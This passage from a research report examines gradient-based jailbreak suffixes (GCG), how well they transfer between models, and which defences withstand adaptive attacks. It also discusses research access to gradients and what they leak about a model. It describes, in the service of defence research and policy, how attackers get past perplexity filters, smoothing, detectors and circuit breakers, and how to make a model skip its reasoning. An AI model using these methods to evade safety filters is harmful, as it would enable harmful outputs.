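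This fits the earlier finding by LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues that successful suffixes shift a model's activations in much the same direction. It also helps explain why some suffixes in the study failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

Suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B worked better on Qwen2.5-3B than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. Ball and colleagues describe this as transfer from a more aligned model to a less aligned one. Searching on a model that resists attacks may produce stronger suffixes, but the difference could just reflect how easy Qwen is to attack, since it was also the easiest of the four models to attack with its own suffixes.

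The number of source models and the length of the suffix have less consistent effects. In the 2023 results, adding Guanaco to the search raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4. Joining three suffixes raised the rate substantially on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, whose replies were often requests for clarification. In the RAILS tests, adding source models also had mixed effects, but short suffixes transferred better than long ones.

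Attackers can control the suffix length and the source models, but they can't measure the better predictors of transfer on a closed model, because both the similarity score and the suffix's push on the target require the target's activations. They have to use public information about how the companies trained the two models to guess whether a suffix will transfer, or test it with queries.

### Tests on newer closed models

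There appear to be few published tests of gradient-found suffixes on the closed models of 2025 and 2026. The closed models in the results above date from 2023 and early 2024, and He and colleagues left gradient attacks out of their comparison on newer ones.

*Snare* (2026), a paper on a defence called TrapSuffix, tests suffixes found on three open models against other models, including closed ones. Suffixes found on Llama-3-8B transferred best. When the researchers added TrapSuffix to Llama-3-8B before searching for suffixes, the average success rate of the resulting suffixes fell by 12.75% on other open models and 4.33% on closed ones.

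*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) tests newer targets, including GPT-4.1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its prompts were designed for systems that generate several candidate answers and choose among them, so it is only indirect evidence about GCG suffixes. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most vulnerable target. Prompts that had succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B transferred best on average. The paper's explanation is that more resistant open models require more sophisticated prompts, which then work on more targets. None of this gives a reliable estimate of how often a GCG suffix from an open model would work on a current leading closed model.

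### Closed models with and without an open relative

A closed model is probably most exposed when its developer has also released a similar model with open weights. Zou and colleagues found that suffixes optimised on Vicuna-7B nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models. But Vicuna was weakly defended, and transfer between the two sizes of Llama-2-Chat failed. Further training can also prevent transfer. *Snare* reports almost no transfer in either direction between a model and a version with a small set of added weights, although those weights were a defence meant to mislead suffix searches. The developer of a closed model with an open relative therefore can't assume that suffixes will or won't transfer, but it can test this by running the search on the open model and trying the results on the closed one.

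If no open model is closely related to the closed one, an attacker has to use an unrelated model or train a copy on the closed model's answers. Angell and colleagues improved transfer between model families by training such copies, but the largest model they copied had 27 billion weights. It is not yet known whether the method works as well on a much larger closed system with filters around it.

In tests by Yang and colleagues, the attack succeeded on 85.2% of requests against Llama-3-8B when it used that model's own gradients, compared with 5.2% when it used strings from Llama-2. Against Llama-2, the corresponding rates were 77.8% and 21.0%. Strings from either Llama model worked on more than 80% of requests against Vicuna and Qwen2, so those models' own gradients could add little. If well-trained closed models behave like the Llama models, access to their gradients would help an attacker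 far more than an unrelated open model does.

An attacker with those gradients could still use an open model. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, first searched on one model for a suffix that produced only the first word of the target opening. They then continued the search on a second model with the full opening, for a total of 500 steps. On Llama-2, starting from a Mistral suffix raised the success rate on test requests from 19.5% with ordinary GCG to 28.9%. The rate rose to 39.0% when both stages were run on Llama-2, so part of the gain came from splitting the search. On Mistral, which ordinary GCG already broke 84.4% of the time, starting from another model's suffix made little consistent difference.

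## Which defences hold when the attacker has gradients?

No well-tested defence reliably stops an attacker who can compute gradients through the whole system and adapts the attack to it. Many defences stop plain GCG, which isn't adapted to them, and some make a successful attack take much more computation. Putting a separate classifier in front of the model also helps, because an attacker can't tell from the model's gradients what the classifier will reject.

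### Filters for improbable text

GCG's suffixes are mostly gibberish, so a simple defence is to reject text that a language model finds improbable. Jain and colleagues measured this with the log perplexity of a prompt with $n$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i}).$$

The filter's limit is the highest score found among the plain AdvBench requests. One version of the filter scores the whole prompt, and another scores each stretch of ten tokens. Suppose a prompt has 80 ordinary tokens that average 3 and 20 suffix tokens that average 11. The whole prompt averages only 4.6, but the stretches inside the suffix score about 11. On five open models, the ten-token version caught every GCG prompt, and the whole-prompt version missed at most 1%.

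An adaptive attacker adds the log perplexity to the loss, with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{perplexity}}.$$

In 2023 this worked poorly. With a weight of $\alpha$ = 0.1 and a 20-token suffix, the attack succeeded on 32% of requests, and only 17% of the prompts passed the ten-token filter. With a 10-token suffix, the attack succeeded on 52% of requests, and 32% of the prompts passed. With larger weights, the attack did worse than sending the request without a suffix.

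Jain and colleagues suspected that the optimiser was too weak to jailbreak the model and keep perplexity low at the same time, and later results support this. GCG lost little of its success when Boreiko and colleagues restricted it to swaps that kept the text plausible, though their filter used word-pair counts instead of a language model. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), BEAST, which builds its suffixes from likely tokens, got past a perplexity filter on a sample of prompts.

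On average, the whole-prompt version of the filter also wrongly flagged 6% of ordinary instructions, and the ten-token version flagged 9%. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high for rejecting prompts outright, but thought the filters could work for choosing which prompts to check further.

### Random changes and paraphrasing

GCG's suffixes are also fragile, because changing one character can split a word into different tokens. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, exploits this. *PUZZLED* (2025) describes it as making random character changes to several copies of a prompt and combining the model's responses.

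Suppose a suffix still works on 30% of the changed copies. If the software makes ten copies and answers only when at least six of them get an answer, the attack succeeds about 5% of the time. An adaptive attacker looks for a suffix that survives the changes, by minimising the average loss over random changes $t$:

$$\min_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[-\log p(y^{*}\mid t(r,s))\big].$$

If this raises the share of copies on which the suffix works to 70%, the attack succeeds 85% of the time. But testing every candidate on ten changed copies takes ten times as much computation.

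Jain and colleagues also tried having ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before it reached the model. A paraphrase keeps a sentence's meaning but is unlikely to reproduce a meaningless string exactly. An adaptive attacker then has to find an input whose paraphrase is itself a working attack, as Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. Paraphrasing can also make ordinary answers worse, so Jain and colleagues suggest using it only on prompts that a filter has flagged.

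### Masked gradients

A paraphraser also blocks the gradient, because it outputs discrete text and the attacker can't simply send the gradient back through it to the original prompt. The weakness may remain, however. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this problem in 2018 for image classifiers, where many defences had seemed strong only because they obscured the gradient.

A toy loss of $(x-3)^2$ shows how this happens. Suppose a defence rounds $x$ to the nearest whole number before computing the loss. At $x$ = 0.2, a small change doesn't affect the loss because $x$ still rounds to 0, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent never moves. Yet $x$ = 3 still gives a loss of zero. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient, which is then −5.6, so gradient descent moves $x$ towards 3.

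A failed gradient attack is weak evidence that a defence is safe. An attacker with gradients can also use any method that doesn't need them. So if a search without gradients breaks a defence that a gradient attack couldn't, the gradient attack failed because of a flaw in the attack.

Gradient masking should weaken GCG less than it weakens attacks on images, because GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates and then measures the true loss of each one. Nurlanov and colleagues found that a random search did about as well on Llama-2, so a defence that spoils only the gradient would probably leave GCG nearly as strong. An attack that follows the gradient at every step, such as one on embeddings, is more vulnerable to masking.

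Gradient attacks can also fail because of poor settings. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced circuit breakers and tested them against an embedding attack, which succeeded on only 15.7% and 9.6% of requests against the two defended models. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) reports 100% success on both models after three simple modifications to the attack. The original attack was very sensitive to its step size, and drawing several replies for each attack also helped.

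### Training against attacks

Adversarial training changes the model's weights $\theta$ so that it behaves well even on the worst input the trainer can find. If $\ell$ measures how badly the model behaves and $T$ is the set of changes an attacker may make to a prompt $x$, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{t\in T}\, \ell\big(\theta, t(x)\big)\Big].$$

After adversarial training, a model refuses even when a prompt contains the suffixes GCG previously found. An attacker can respond by running a new search on the trained model or by using a kind of attack that the training didn't cover. According to Nasr and colleagues, this is why training on a fixed set of old attacks generalises badly. In work on images, adversarial training gave meaningful protection only when it searched for new attacks throughout training, and only against the kind of attack it searched for.

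Howe and colleagues trained classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights in rounds against GCG, then attacked them again. On a spam-detection task, the attacker needed more computation to maintain a 2% success rate as the defender trained longer, but the attacker's computation grew more slowly than the defender's. If it grew with the square root of the defender's, for example, quadrupling the defender's computation would only double the attacker's.

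The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues say it could eventually reverse, but this would require the trend to continue well beyond the sizes they tested. Most of their tasks were also classification tasks, so it is unclear how well the rates apply to a chat model's refusals.

Circuit-breaker training uses one set of examples on which the model should break off and another on which it should behave as before. Plain GCG nearly always failed against this defence, probably in part because GCG rewards only the opening of a reply and the defence can still disrupt what follows. GCG did much better when Geisler and colleagues rewarded the whole answer. Nasr and colleagues later reached a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench without using gradients.

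### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published attacks on twelve defences. Some defend against jailbreaks, and others against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI system reads. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The table gives the new rates, in percent, for automated attacks. The four filters were tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

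| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Search | over 95 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | over 95 |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found using gradients | Reinforcement learning | 98 |
| | | Gradients | 96 |
| Circuit breakers | Trains the model to disrupt harmful output | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
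| StruQ | Trains on examples of injection | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains on examples of injection | Search | 96 |
| Protect AI | Separate detector | Search | 90 |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | Search | 94 |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | Search | 71 |
| Model Armor | Separate detector | Search | 90 |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | over 80 |
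| MELON | Runs the system again with a different task and compares its actions | Search | 76 to 95 |

The figure for Data Sentinel is the system's accuracy on the task that the attacker substituted for the user's. For MELON, the attack success rate was 76% when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. Given that knowledge, the search produced instructions that applied only in the first run.

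The reinforcement learning attack updated a language model's weights to reward high-scoring attempts. The model made five attempts at a time and saw the target's reply and a score after each. On RPO and circuit breakers, the score combined a judge's verdict with the probability of a chosen harmful text, so these attacks needed the target's output probabilities but not its gradients. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per task. Successful searches typically took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence.

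The search nearly always succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open models, but against GPT-5 Mini it succeeded only 75% of the time without a defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these rates.

In the fourth kind of attack, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and the automated search attacked, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours people, because hundreds of them could try each combination and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. All 29 involved prompt injection, so they don't show how people and automated search compare on jailbreaks.

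Nasr and colleagues used gradients only against RPO, where they ran GCG in its original form. Their judgement that gradient attacks were still unreliable therefore rests mostly on the computation and tuning these attacks need and their weak record elsewhere. In 2026, Panfilov and colleagues had AI agents design gradient attacks, which succeeded on all 50 test instructions against Meta-SecAlign-70B. This is good evidence that a well-designed gradient attack can be reliable when the attacker has the weights and wants one fixed output. Panfilov and colleagues argue that every new defence should at least have to withstand attacks that agents design against it.

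### A model and a deployed system

Someone who downloads a model can run it without any filter or paraphraser its developer uses. Only protection in the weights remains, and the attacker can try to train that away too. In a deployed system, the provider runs any filter or paraphraser, so the attacker can't remove it.

Suppose an attacker has the gradients of a company's main model, but the company also runs a separate classifier that reads each prompt. If the attacker had both sets of weights, a single search could lower the sum

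$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}(x) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifier}}(x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight on getting past the classifier. With the main model's gradients alone, the attacker can compute only the first term. A prompt that lowers it may be just as easy for the classifier to catch, or easier.

The attacker can still send finished jailbreaks and see which ones get through. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance of passing the classifier, and the company closes an account after five flagged prompts. At least one of the first five would get through 23% of the time, so the attacker would need four or five accounts on average. Without gradients, the attacker would also have to develop the jailbreaks through queries, which would risk many more flags. Account limits therefore protect less against someone who can do most of the search offline.

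Keeping a classifier's weights secret doesn't make it safe. Jain and colleagues note that researchers broke detectors of adversarial images without seeing the detectors' weights. Nasr and colleagues' search attack had access to each detector's confidence score, which a real provider could hide. But the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack succeeded against two deployed safeguards with only their flags as feedback, though it used accounts exempt from bans. If a company uses an open classifier, an attacker can also compute its gradients, as Panfilov and colleagues did with OpenAI's open safeguard model.

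*SelfGrader* (2026) reports that a newer detector, which uses the scores of selected tokens, withstood several adaptive attacks, including TAP and a random search aimed at the detector. The detector's designers ran these tests themselves, and the designers of most of the twelve defences above had also reported good results.

Detectors can also make a system less useful. With Protect AI or PIGuard, the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed fell from 74% to 39%. With PromptGuard it fell only to 72%, according to a table by Nasr and colleagues, although they write that all the filters substantially reduced usefulness.

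An operator's instructions can change a model's resistance to jailbreaks. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, generated jailbreaks on seven open models without a system prompt, then tried the same jailbreaks after giving each model one of five personality descriptions. The success rate rose from 2% to 58% in one case, on Llama-2-7B, and fell from 54% to 2% in another, on Llama-3.1-8B.

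At least one description raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, but this is about what chance would produce, so it doesn't show a general weakening. If the six conditions were equally likely to come out highest, one of the five descriptions would beat the original in five sixths of the combinations, or 17.5 of 21. The large individual changes still show that a test on a bare model may be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in a product. The study didn't include GCG, whose suffixes might be even more sensitive to a changed prompt.

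### Larger models

Model size alone is not a reliable defence. Howe and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on classifiers that had no safety training. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

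Safety training changed this. Among chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger the model, the worse GCG did. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from each example in safety training. Their comparison is stronger evidence than Tan and colleagues' comparison of three models from different companies.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tests newer and larger models, but it reuses suffixes optimised on Qwen3-4B. The table gives success rates in percent on 20 tasks.

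| Target | Separate suffix for each task | Universal suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

The paper suggests that size and reasoning each give a modest benefit. But most of the fall in the first column comes from moving to a different model, and the versions with 32 and 235 billion weights show almost no difference. The low rate on GPT-5 also doesn't show how that model would fare against an attacker who had its gradients.

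### Longer reasoning

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI could compute gradients on their own reasoning models, and tested whether more reasoning helped against gradient-based attacks. They gave o1-mini and o1-preview maths problems with a block of text that the models had been told to ignore. The attack filled this block with embedding vectors optimised to make a wrong answer likely, such as the correct answer plus one. The researchers optimised the vectors on some problems and tested them on others.

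More reasoning lowered the attack's success rate on nearly all the tasks, but with several vectors and no limit on their length, the attack soon succeeded almost every time. Some of these vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the length of an ordinary embedding. When the vectors were kept to normal length, more reasoning helped, but attacks with enough vectors still worked well. An attacker limited to text would have less freedom, so these results may understate how well more reasoning protects against text attacks.

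The benefit was also less clear for harmful requests than for maths. An attacker model that kept rewriting such requests still succeeded within a few tries, however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the test, in which the attacker often made the request so harmless that answering it broke no rule. Human testers, however, needed more attempts when the models reasoned longer, averaging 11 at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest.

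Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning also protects smaller open models, but only if the attacker can't see the reasoning. When the intermediate steps were visible, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One likely reason is that a longer chain of reasoning has more places where forbidden material can appear. Anyone who runs a model from its weights can read all of its reasoning.

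An attacker with gradients may also be able to make a model skip its reasoning. In their attacks on OpenAI's safeguard model, Panfilov and colleagues chose a target text that immediately closed the reasoning section and gave a verdict of "safe". Zaremba and colleagues found a written prompt that also made models think less, and note that a provider could watch for unusually short reasoning.

In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose that extra reasoning helps only when a model is already robust enough to understand the attacked input. Their evidence comes mostly from images. They used gradients to alter images so that three models would output a chosen insult, and tested whether telling the models to ignore text in the image weakened the attack. On the model with the most adversarial training, this instruction raised the attacker's loss after 300 steps from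 12.4 to 21.1. It made almost no difference on a model with some adversarial training, and the attack succeeded against a model with none. In a separate test, a reasoning model built on gpt-oss-20B gained little from longer reasoning until the researchers trained the part that processes images to resist attacks.

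## What should be weighed before giving outside researchers gradients?

Gradients would let outside researchers test a closed model's worst behaviour more thoroughly and check whether a defence works. Much of the risk comes from what researchers may receive with them, such as unlimited queries, freedom from account bans or the model's weights. A developer can provide gradients without these, but gradients alone reveal some facts about the model's design.

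### The case for research access

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need the strongest available attacks, even if the public will only ever have query access to the model. They describe many black-box attacks as inefficient versions of white-box ones. Some, for example, use a large number of queries to estimate a gradient that someone with the weights could compute exactly.

This argument has weakened for text attacks since 2024. Casper and colleagues already conceded that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive, and in later tests templates and attacker models usually needed less computation than GCG. But they argued that white-box attacks find different failures, and this point has held up better. Extra safety training on Qwen3-4B, for example, made PAIR succeed less often but GCG more often. An auditor who ran only PAIR would have concluded that the training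 had made the model safer. A random search over tokens might have found the same weakness, but it needs the probability that the model's reply begins with chosen words, which closed APIs rarely provide.

A researcher with gradients can also check whether a defence merely hides them. If $e$ is the input vector, $g$ the gradient there and $\varepsilon$ a small number, a step against the gradient should lower the loss by about

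$$\mathcal{L}(e)-\mathcal{L}(e-\varepsilon g)\approx \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

With a gradient of length 2 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the predicted fall in the loss is 0.04. If the loss barely changes, or rises, the gradient is a poor predictor of the loss, and a failed gradient attack is weak evidence that the defence works. The researcher should also try larger steps, because a defence that rounds its input can have a gradient of zero and still fail once the input changes enough.

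Circuit breakers, a defense against jailbreaks, show why outside researchers might want to run gradient-based attacks themselves. The embedding attack in the original tests was too weak, and other researchers could show this because they had the model's weights. If the model had been closed, only the developer's staff could have found the mistake.

Gradients are less important for studying why refusals fail. Research on refusal directions mostly compares activations, which a developer could provide separately. But gradients can help researchers choose which activations to test. Suppose an activation is 2 and the gradient of the token-forcing loss with respect to it is 0.3. Setting the activation to zero should lower the loss by about 0.6, which would make the compliant opening about 1.8 times as likely, so this activation probably contributes to the refusal. One backward pass gives such an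 estimate for every activation in the model, and researchers can then directly test the activations with the largest estimates.

### Arguments for less access

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, start from the principle that researchers should get the minimum access their work requires. After reviewing 66 safety papers and interviewing 12 researchers, they concluded that gradients were essential for some research on robustness. They still left access to model internals out of the research API they recommended, because they considered internals sensitive and the methods for using them immature.

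The second reason is out of date for jailbreak research, since they collected their papers in April 2023, three months before GCG appeared. Their evidence on robustness was also thin, with only seven papers. Their proposed API does include fine-tuning, which can undo a model's safety training with a few examples, so fine-tuning is probably riskier than input gradients for anyone worried about harmful answers.

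*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit and considers when auditors need more. Queries show how the real system behaves and carry less risk. Casper and colleagues reply that queries easily miss rare failures because there are so many possible inputs, and that no finite number of queries can show that a failure doesn't exist. Gradient attacks can't show this either, but they give auditors another way to look for failures.

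A developer could also run the gradient attacks itself and publish the results. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer has a conflict of interest that outsiders don't, and can choose which runs to report. Published defences support their concern, since most of the twelve that Nasr and colleagues broke had been published with attack success rates near zero.

### Four things that may arrive together

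An outside researcher may receive gradients, unlimited private queries, an account that the provider won't ban, or the weights. An attack's chance of working on the public product depends on which of these the researcher used to find it.

A suffix found with gradients should work fairly well on the public model if the weights are the same. In Yang and colleagues' tests, strings worked far better on the Llama model they came from than on the other model. But a public product may have a different system prompt and a separate classifier, and Charnock and colleagues note that a model can change significantly between an evaluation and its release. The main model's gradients don't show how to get past the classifier, so a developer could withhold the classifier's gradients to make direct reuse harder. But researchers then couldn't run a joint search against the whole system, which is the worst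 case they may most want to test.

Unlimited queries to the complete system, including its filters, can put the public product at more risk than gradients from the model alone, because any attack that works on the complete system has already got past the filters. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack needed hundreds of thousands of queries, but a finished jailbreak that works on many requests takes far fewer to use.

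Being safe from bans mainly helps an attacker while searching for a jailbreak. Once it is found, someone can use it from an ordinary account if it works reliably. Best-of-N prompts usually failed when researchers sent them again, so anyone using them would still get refusals and possibly warnings.

The weights allow embedding attacks and retraining. Neither works directly on a product that accepts only text, but that limit does little to protect the developer, because someone who has the weights no longer needs the product. The developer also can't revoke access to a copied file the way it can close an account.

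Evaluators sometimes get a "helpful-only" model, a version that hasn't been trained to refuse requests. Charnock and colleagues classify this as black-box access and warn that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help with a cyberattack. This evaluator wouldn't need a jailbreak to get harmful answers, so gradients of the public version would help them only to find a jailbreak that other people could use.

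### What gradients reveal about the model

A gradient over one-hot tokens contains information about the embedding matrix. Let $E$ be this matrix, with one row of $d$ numbers for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. The number $d$ is the model's hidden width. If $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to the vector at position $i$, the entry for token $v$ is $E_v\cdot g_i$, so the whole one-hot gradient is

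$$u_i = E\,g_i.$$

Each $u_i$ has $V$ entries but depends on only $d$ numbers. A researcher who collects $n$ such gradients and puts them side by side gets

$$U = [u_1\;\cdots\;u_n] = E\,[g_1\;\cdots\;g_n] = EG, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(U)\le d.$$

The rank is the number of linearly independent columns. If the columns of $E$ are independent, as they normally are, the rank stops rising at $d$ once the researcher has at least $d$ sufficiently varied gradients, which reveals the width. The columns of $U$ then span the same space as the columns of $E$.

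The five-token example from the description of GCG shows this. Its embeddings were −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and its gradients were −2 and −1.5, so the one-hot gradients are (2, 0, −2, −4, −6) and (1.5, 0, −1.5, −3, −4.5). The second list is three quarters of the first, so the embedding width is 1, and either list gives the embeddings up to a common factor.

In a larger model the unknown factor is a whole matrix. For any invertible $d\times d$ matrix $A$,

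$$EG = (EA)(A^{-1}G),$$

so the gradients alone can't distinguish $E$ from $EA$. In Llama-2-7B, with 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, this leaves about 17 million of the embedding matrix's 131 million numbers undetermined. Real gradients also contain rounding errors, so the researcher would look for a sharp drop in the singular values of $U$ instead of an exact rank.

A standard GCG search with 500 steps and 20 suffix positions computes 10,000 gradient vectors, more than the 4,096 needed to reveal Llama-2-7B's hidden width. Many of these vectors will be similar because each step changes only one token, but a few searches with different requests should be enough. A gradient quota low enough to hide the width would therefore probably prevent a normal search too.

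Log-probabilities can leak the same kind of information, because the model computes its logits by multiplying a vector of width $d$ by another large matrix. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Carlini and others on recovering architectural details this way. A developer that already gives researchers full logits reveals its model's width even if it withholds gradients.

It is much harder to reconstruct the rest of the model. In a very small network, changes in the gradient can expose individual weights. Take the function

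$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(0,x_1)+2\max(0,\,x_1+3x_2-1).$$

At (1, −0.1) the second part is off and the gradient is (1, 0). At (1, 0.1) it is on and the gradient is (3, 6). The difference, (2, 6), is twice the weights inside the second part, (1, 3). This method doesn't apply directly to large language models, because they have many layers and mostly use smooth functions. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients could help outsiders recover parameters or even weights, citing Milli and others (2018) and Zanella-Béguelin and others (2021).

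A gradient at 20 positions of Llama-2-7B contains 81,920 independent numbers, so it would take roughly 85,000 such gradients to match the number of unknown weights. Solving for the weights would be far harder than collecting the data. With 1,000 positions per prompt, the count falls to about 1,700 gradients, so a quota should limit positions as well as requests.

Gradients with respect to the weights, which are the kind in Bucknall and Trager's taxonomy, reveal more than input gradients. If a layer multiplies its input activations $a$ by a matrix $W$, and $\delta$ is the gradient at the layer's output, then

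$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}=\delta a^{\top}.$$

For a single input, every row of a linear layer's weight gradient is a multiple of the layer's input activations $a$, so the gradient reveals those activations up to scale. Casper and colleagues warn that outsiders who also see products of weights and activations may be able to reconstruct the model's parameters. With enough independent inputs as the columns of a matrix $A$, and the layer's outputs $Z = WA$, they could compute $W = ZA^{-1}$. Text jailbreaks don't require weight gradients or activations, so a developer can withhold both.

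### Ways to provide gradients

The safest arrangement depends on which risk the developer wants to remove. The table compares five possibilities.

| What the researcher gets | Risk it removes | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | None by technical means | Theft, retraining, and private attacks without limit |
| Full access on the developer's premises | Most chances to copy the weights | The researcher can leave with a working suffix |
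| Gradients through an API, with logs and quotas | Direct copying of the weights, and unlimited or secret queries | Leaks through the gradients, and working suffixes |
| Only the shortlists of tokens | Most of the numerical leak as well | Working suffixes |
| Only the results of code that the developer runs | Access to working suffixes, if the results omit them | Mistakes that the researcher can't see |

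Casper and colleagues compare on-site work to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Working on site gives researchers the most freedom without letting the weights leave the building, but it is expensive. Searching bags and blocking file transfers also do little to stop researchers from taking jailbreaks with them, since a 20-token suffix is short enough to write on a scrap of paper. The developer would have to rely on confidentiality agreements, as it already does with its own employees.

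With an API, the developer computes each gradient on its own servers and can record who asked for it. For GCG, the developer could return only a shortlist of the 256 best tokens for each position, without their scores. This is a promising compromise because GCG uses the gradient only to choose which tokens to test, so the search would proceed exactly as before. The order and membership of the lists would still reveal a little about the embeddings. Shortlists wouldn't support embedding attacks or the check for masked gradients, which need the gradient values.

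The API would also have to score the candidates, which takes 256,000 forward passes in a standard GCG search, in addition to the 500 gradients. A quota that allows that many forward passes also allows a full random search without gradients, which did about as well as GCG on Llama-2. A developer that provides the loss for that many prompts therefore can't expect much extra protection from withholding the gradient.

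For the last arrangement in the table, Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors write their tests using a mock version of the model and the developer runs the code on the real one. If the developer returns only success rates, no jailbreak leaves its servers, but the researchers can't read the model's answers. That is a serious drawback because automated judges often mistake harmless replies for harmful ones. A better version might let researchers inspect a sample of the answers on site.

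Encryption and secure hardware could allow deeper access without exposing either side's secrets. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that these tools probably still needed to be more efficient for large computations, and that secure enclaves (protected areas of a processor) required all parties to be online at the same time.

Logging researchers' activity protects the developer against misuse, but it can also show the developer which tests to prepare for. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses this risk by barring companies from storing or analysing external evaluators' inputs and outputs without their express permission. A company that follows the code would have to agree with the researchers on what its security staff may record.

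### Practice and rules in 2026

In early 2026, outside evaluators with black-box access could sometimes see the model's written reasoning, but Charnock and colleagues report that developers were inconsistent in what they provided. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Deadlines this short would also limit the value of gradients, because a gradient attack with the wrong settings can make a weak defence look strong.

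Governments have tested many models, but the number of evaluations doesn't show how deep the evaluators' access was. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The US government report *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties* (NTIA, 2024) recommends vetting researchers before giving them sensitive access, then monitoring and limiting what they do.

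For a Google-supported report published by RUSI, a British security think tank, Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts. They put gradients, weights and training data in the highest of three access levels. They list jailbreaks separately from model theft and from reconstructing a model's capabilities, which is useful because the same precaution rarely prevents all three. But putting gradients and weights in one level obscures the difference between giving researchers an API that returns gradients and giving them a copy of the model. As of May 2026, they found no widely accepted framework linking each type of evaluation to the access it needs.

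The appendix on model evaluations in the EU code, published in July 2025, requires adequate access for evaluation teams, including activations, gradients and logits "as appropriate", and the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. Companies must weigh the security risks of deeper access and take suitable precautions. The same access rules apply to independent external evaluators, whom companies must normally involve. A company can skip external evaluation if its model is similar to one already judged safe enough, or if it has searched and found no qualified evaluator.

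The code doesn't bind every developer. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the code or in other ways. The European Commission says the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access to models, were due to start on 2 August 2026.

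The code also names gradients without requiring them. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access could satisfy the code as current "best practice", and they class white-box access among its "more innovative" methods. Another provision requires evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. For a closed model, those people normally have no access to gradients, so a company could argue that black-box tests are enough. That argument would be harder to make if the company planned to release the weights or thought someone might steal them.
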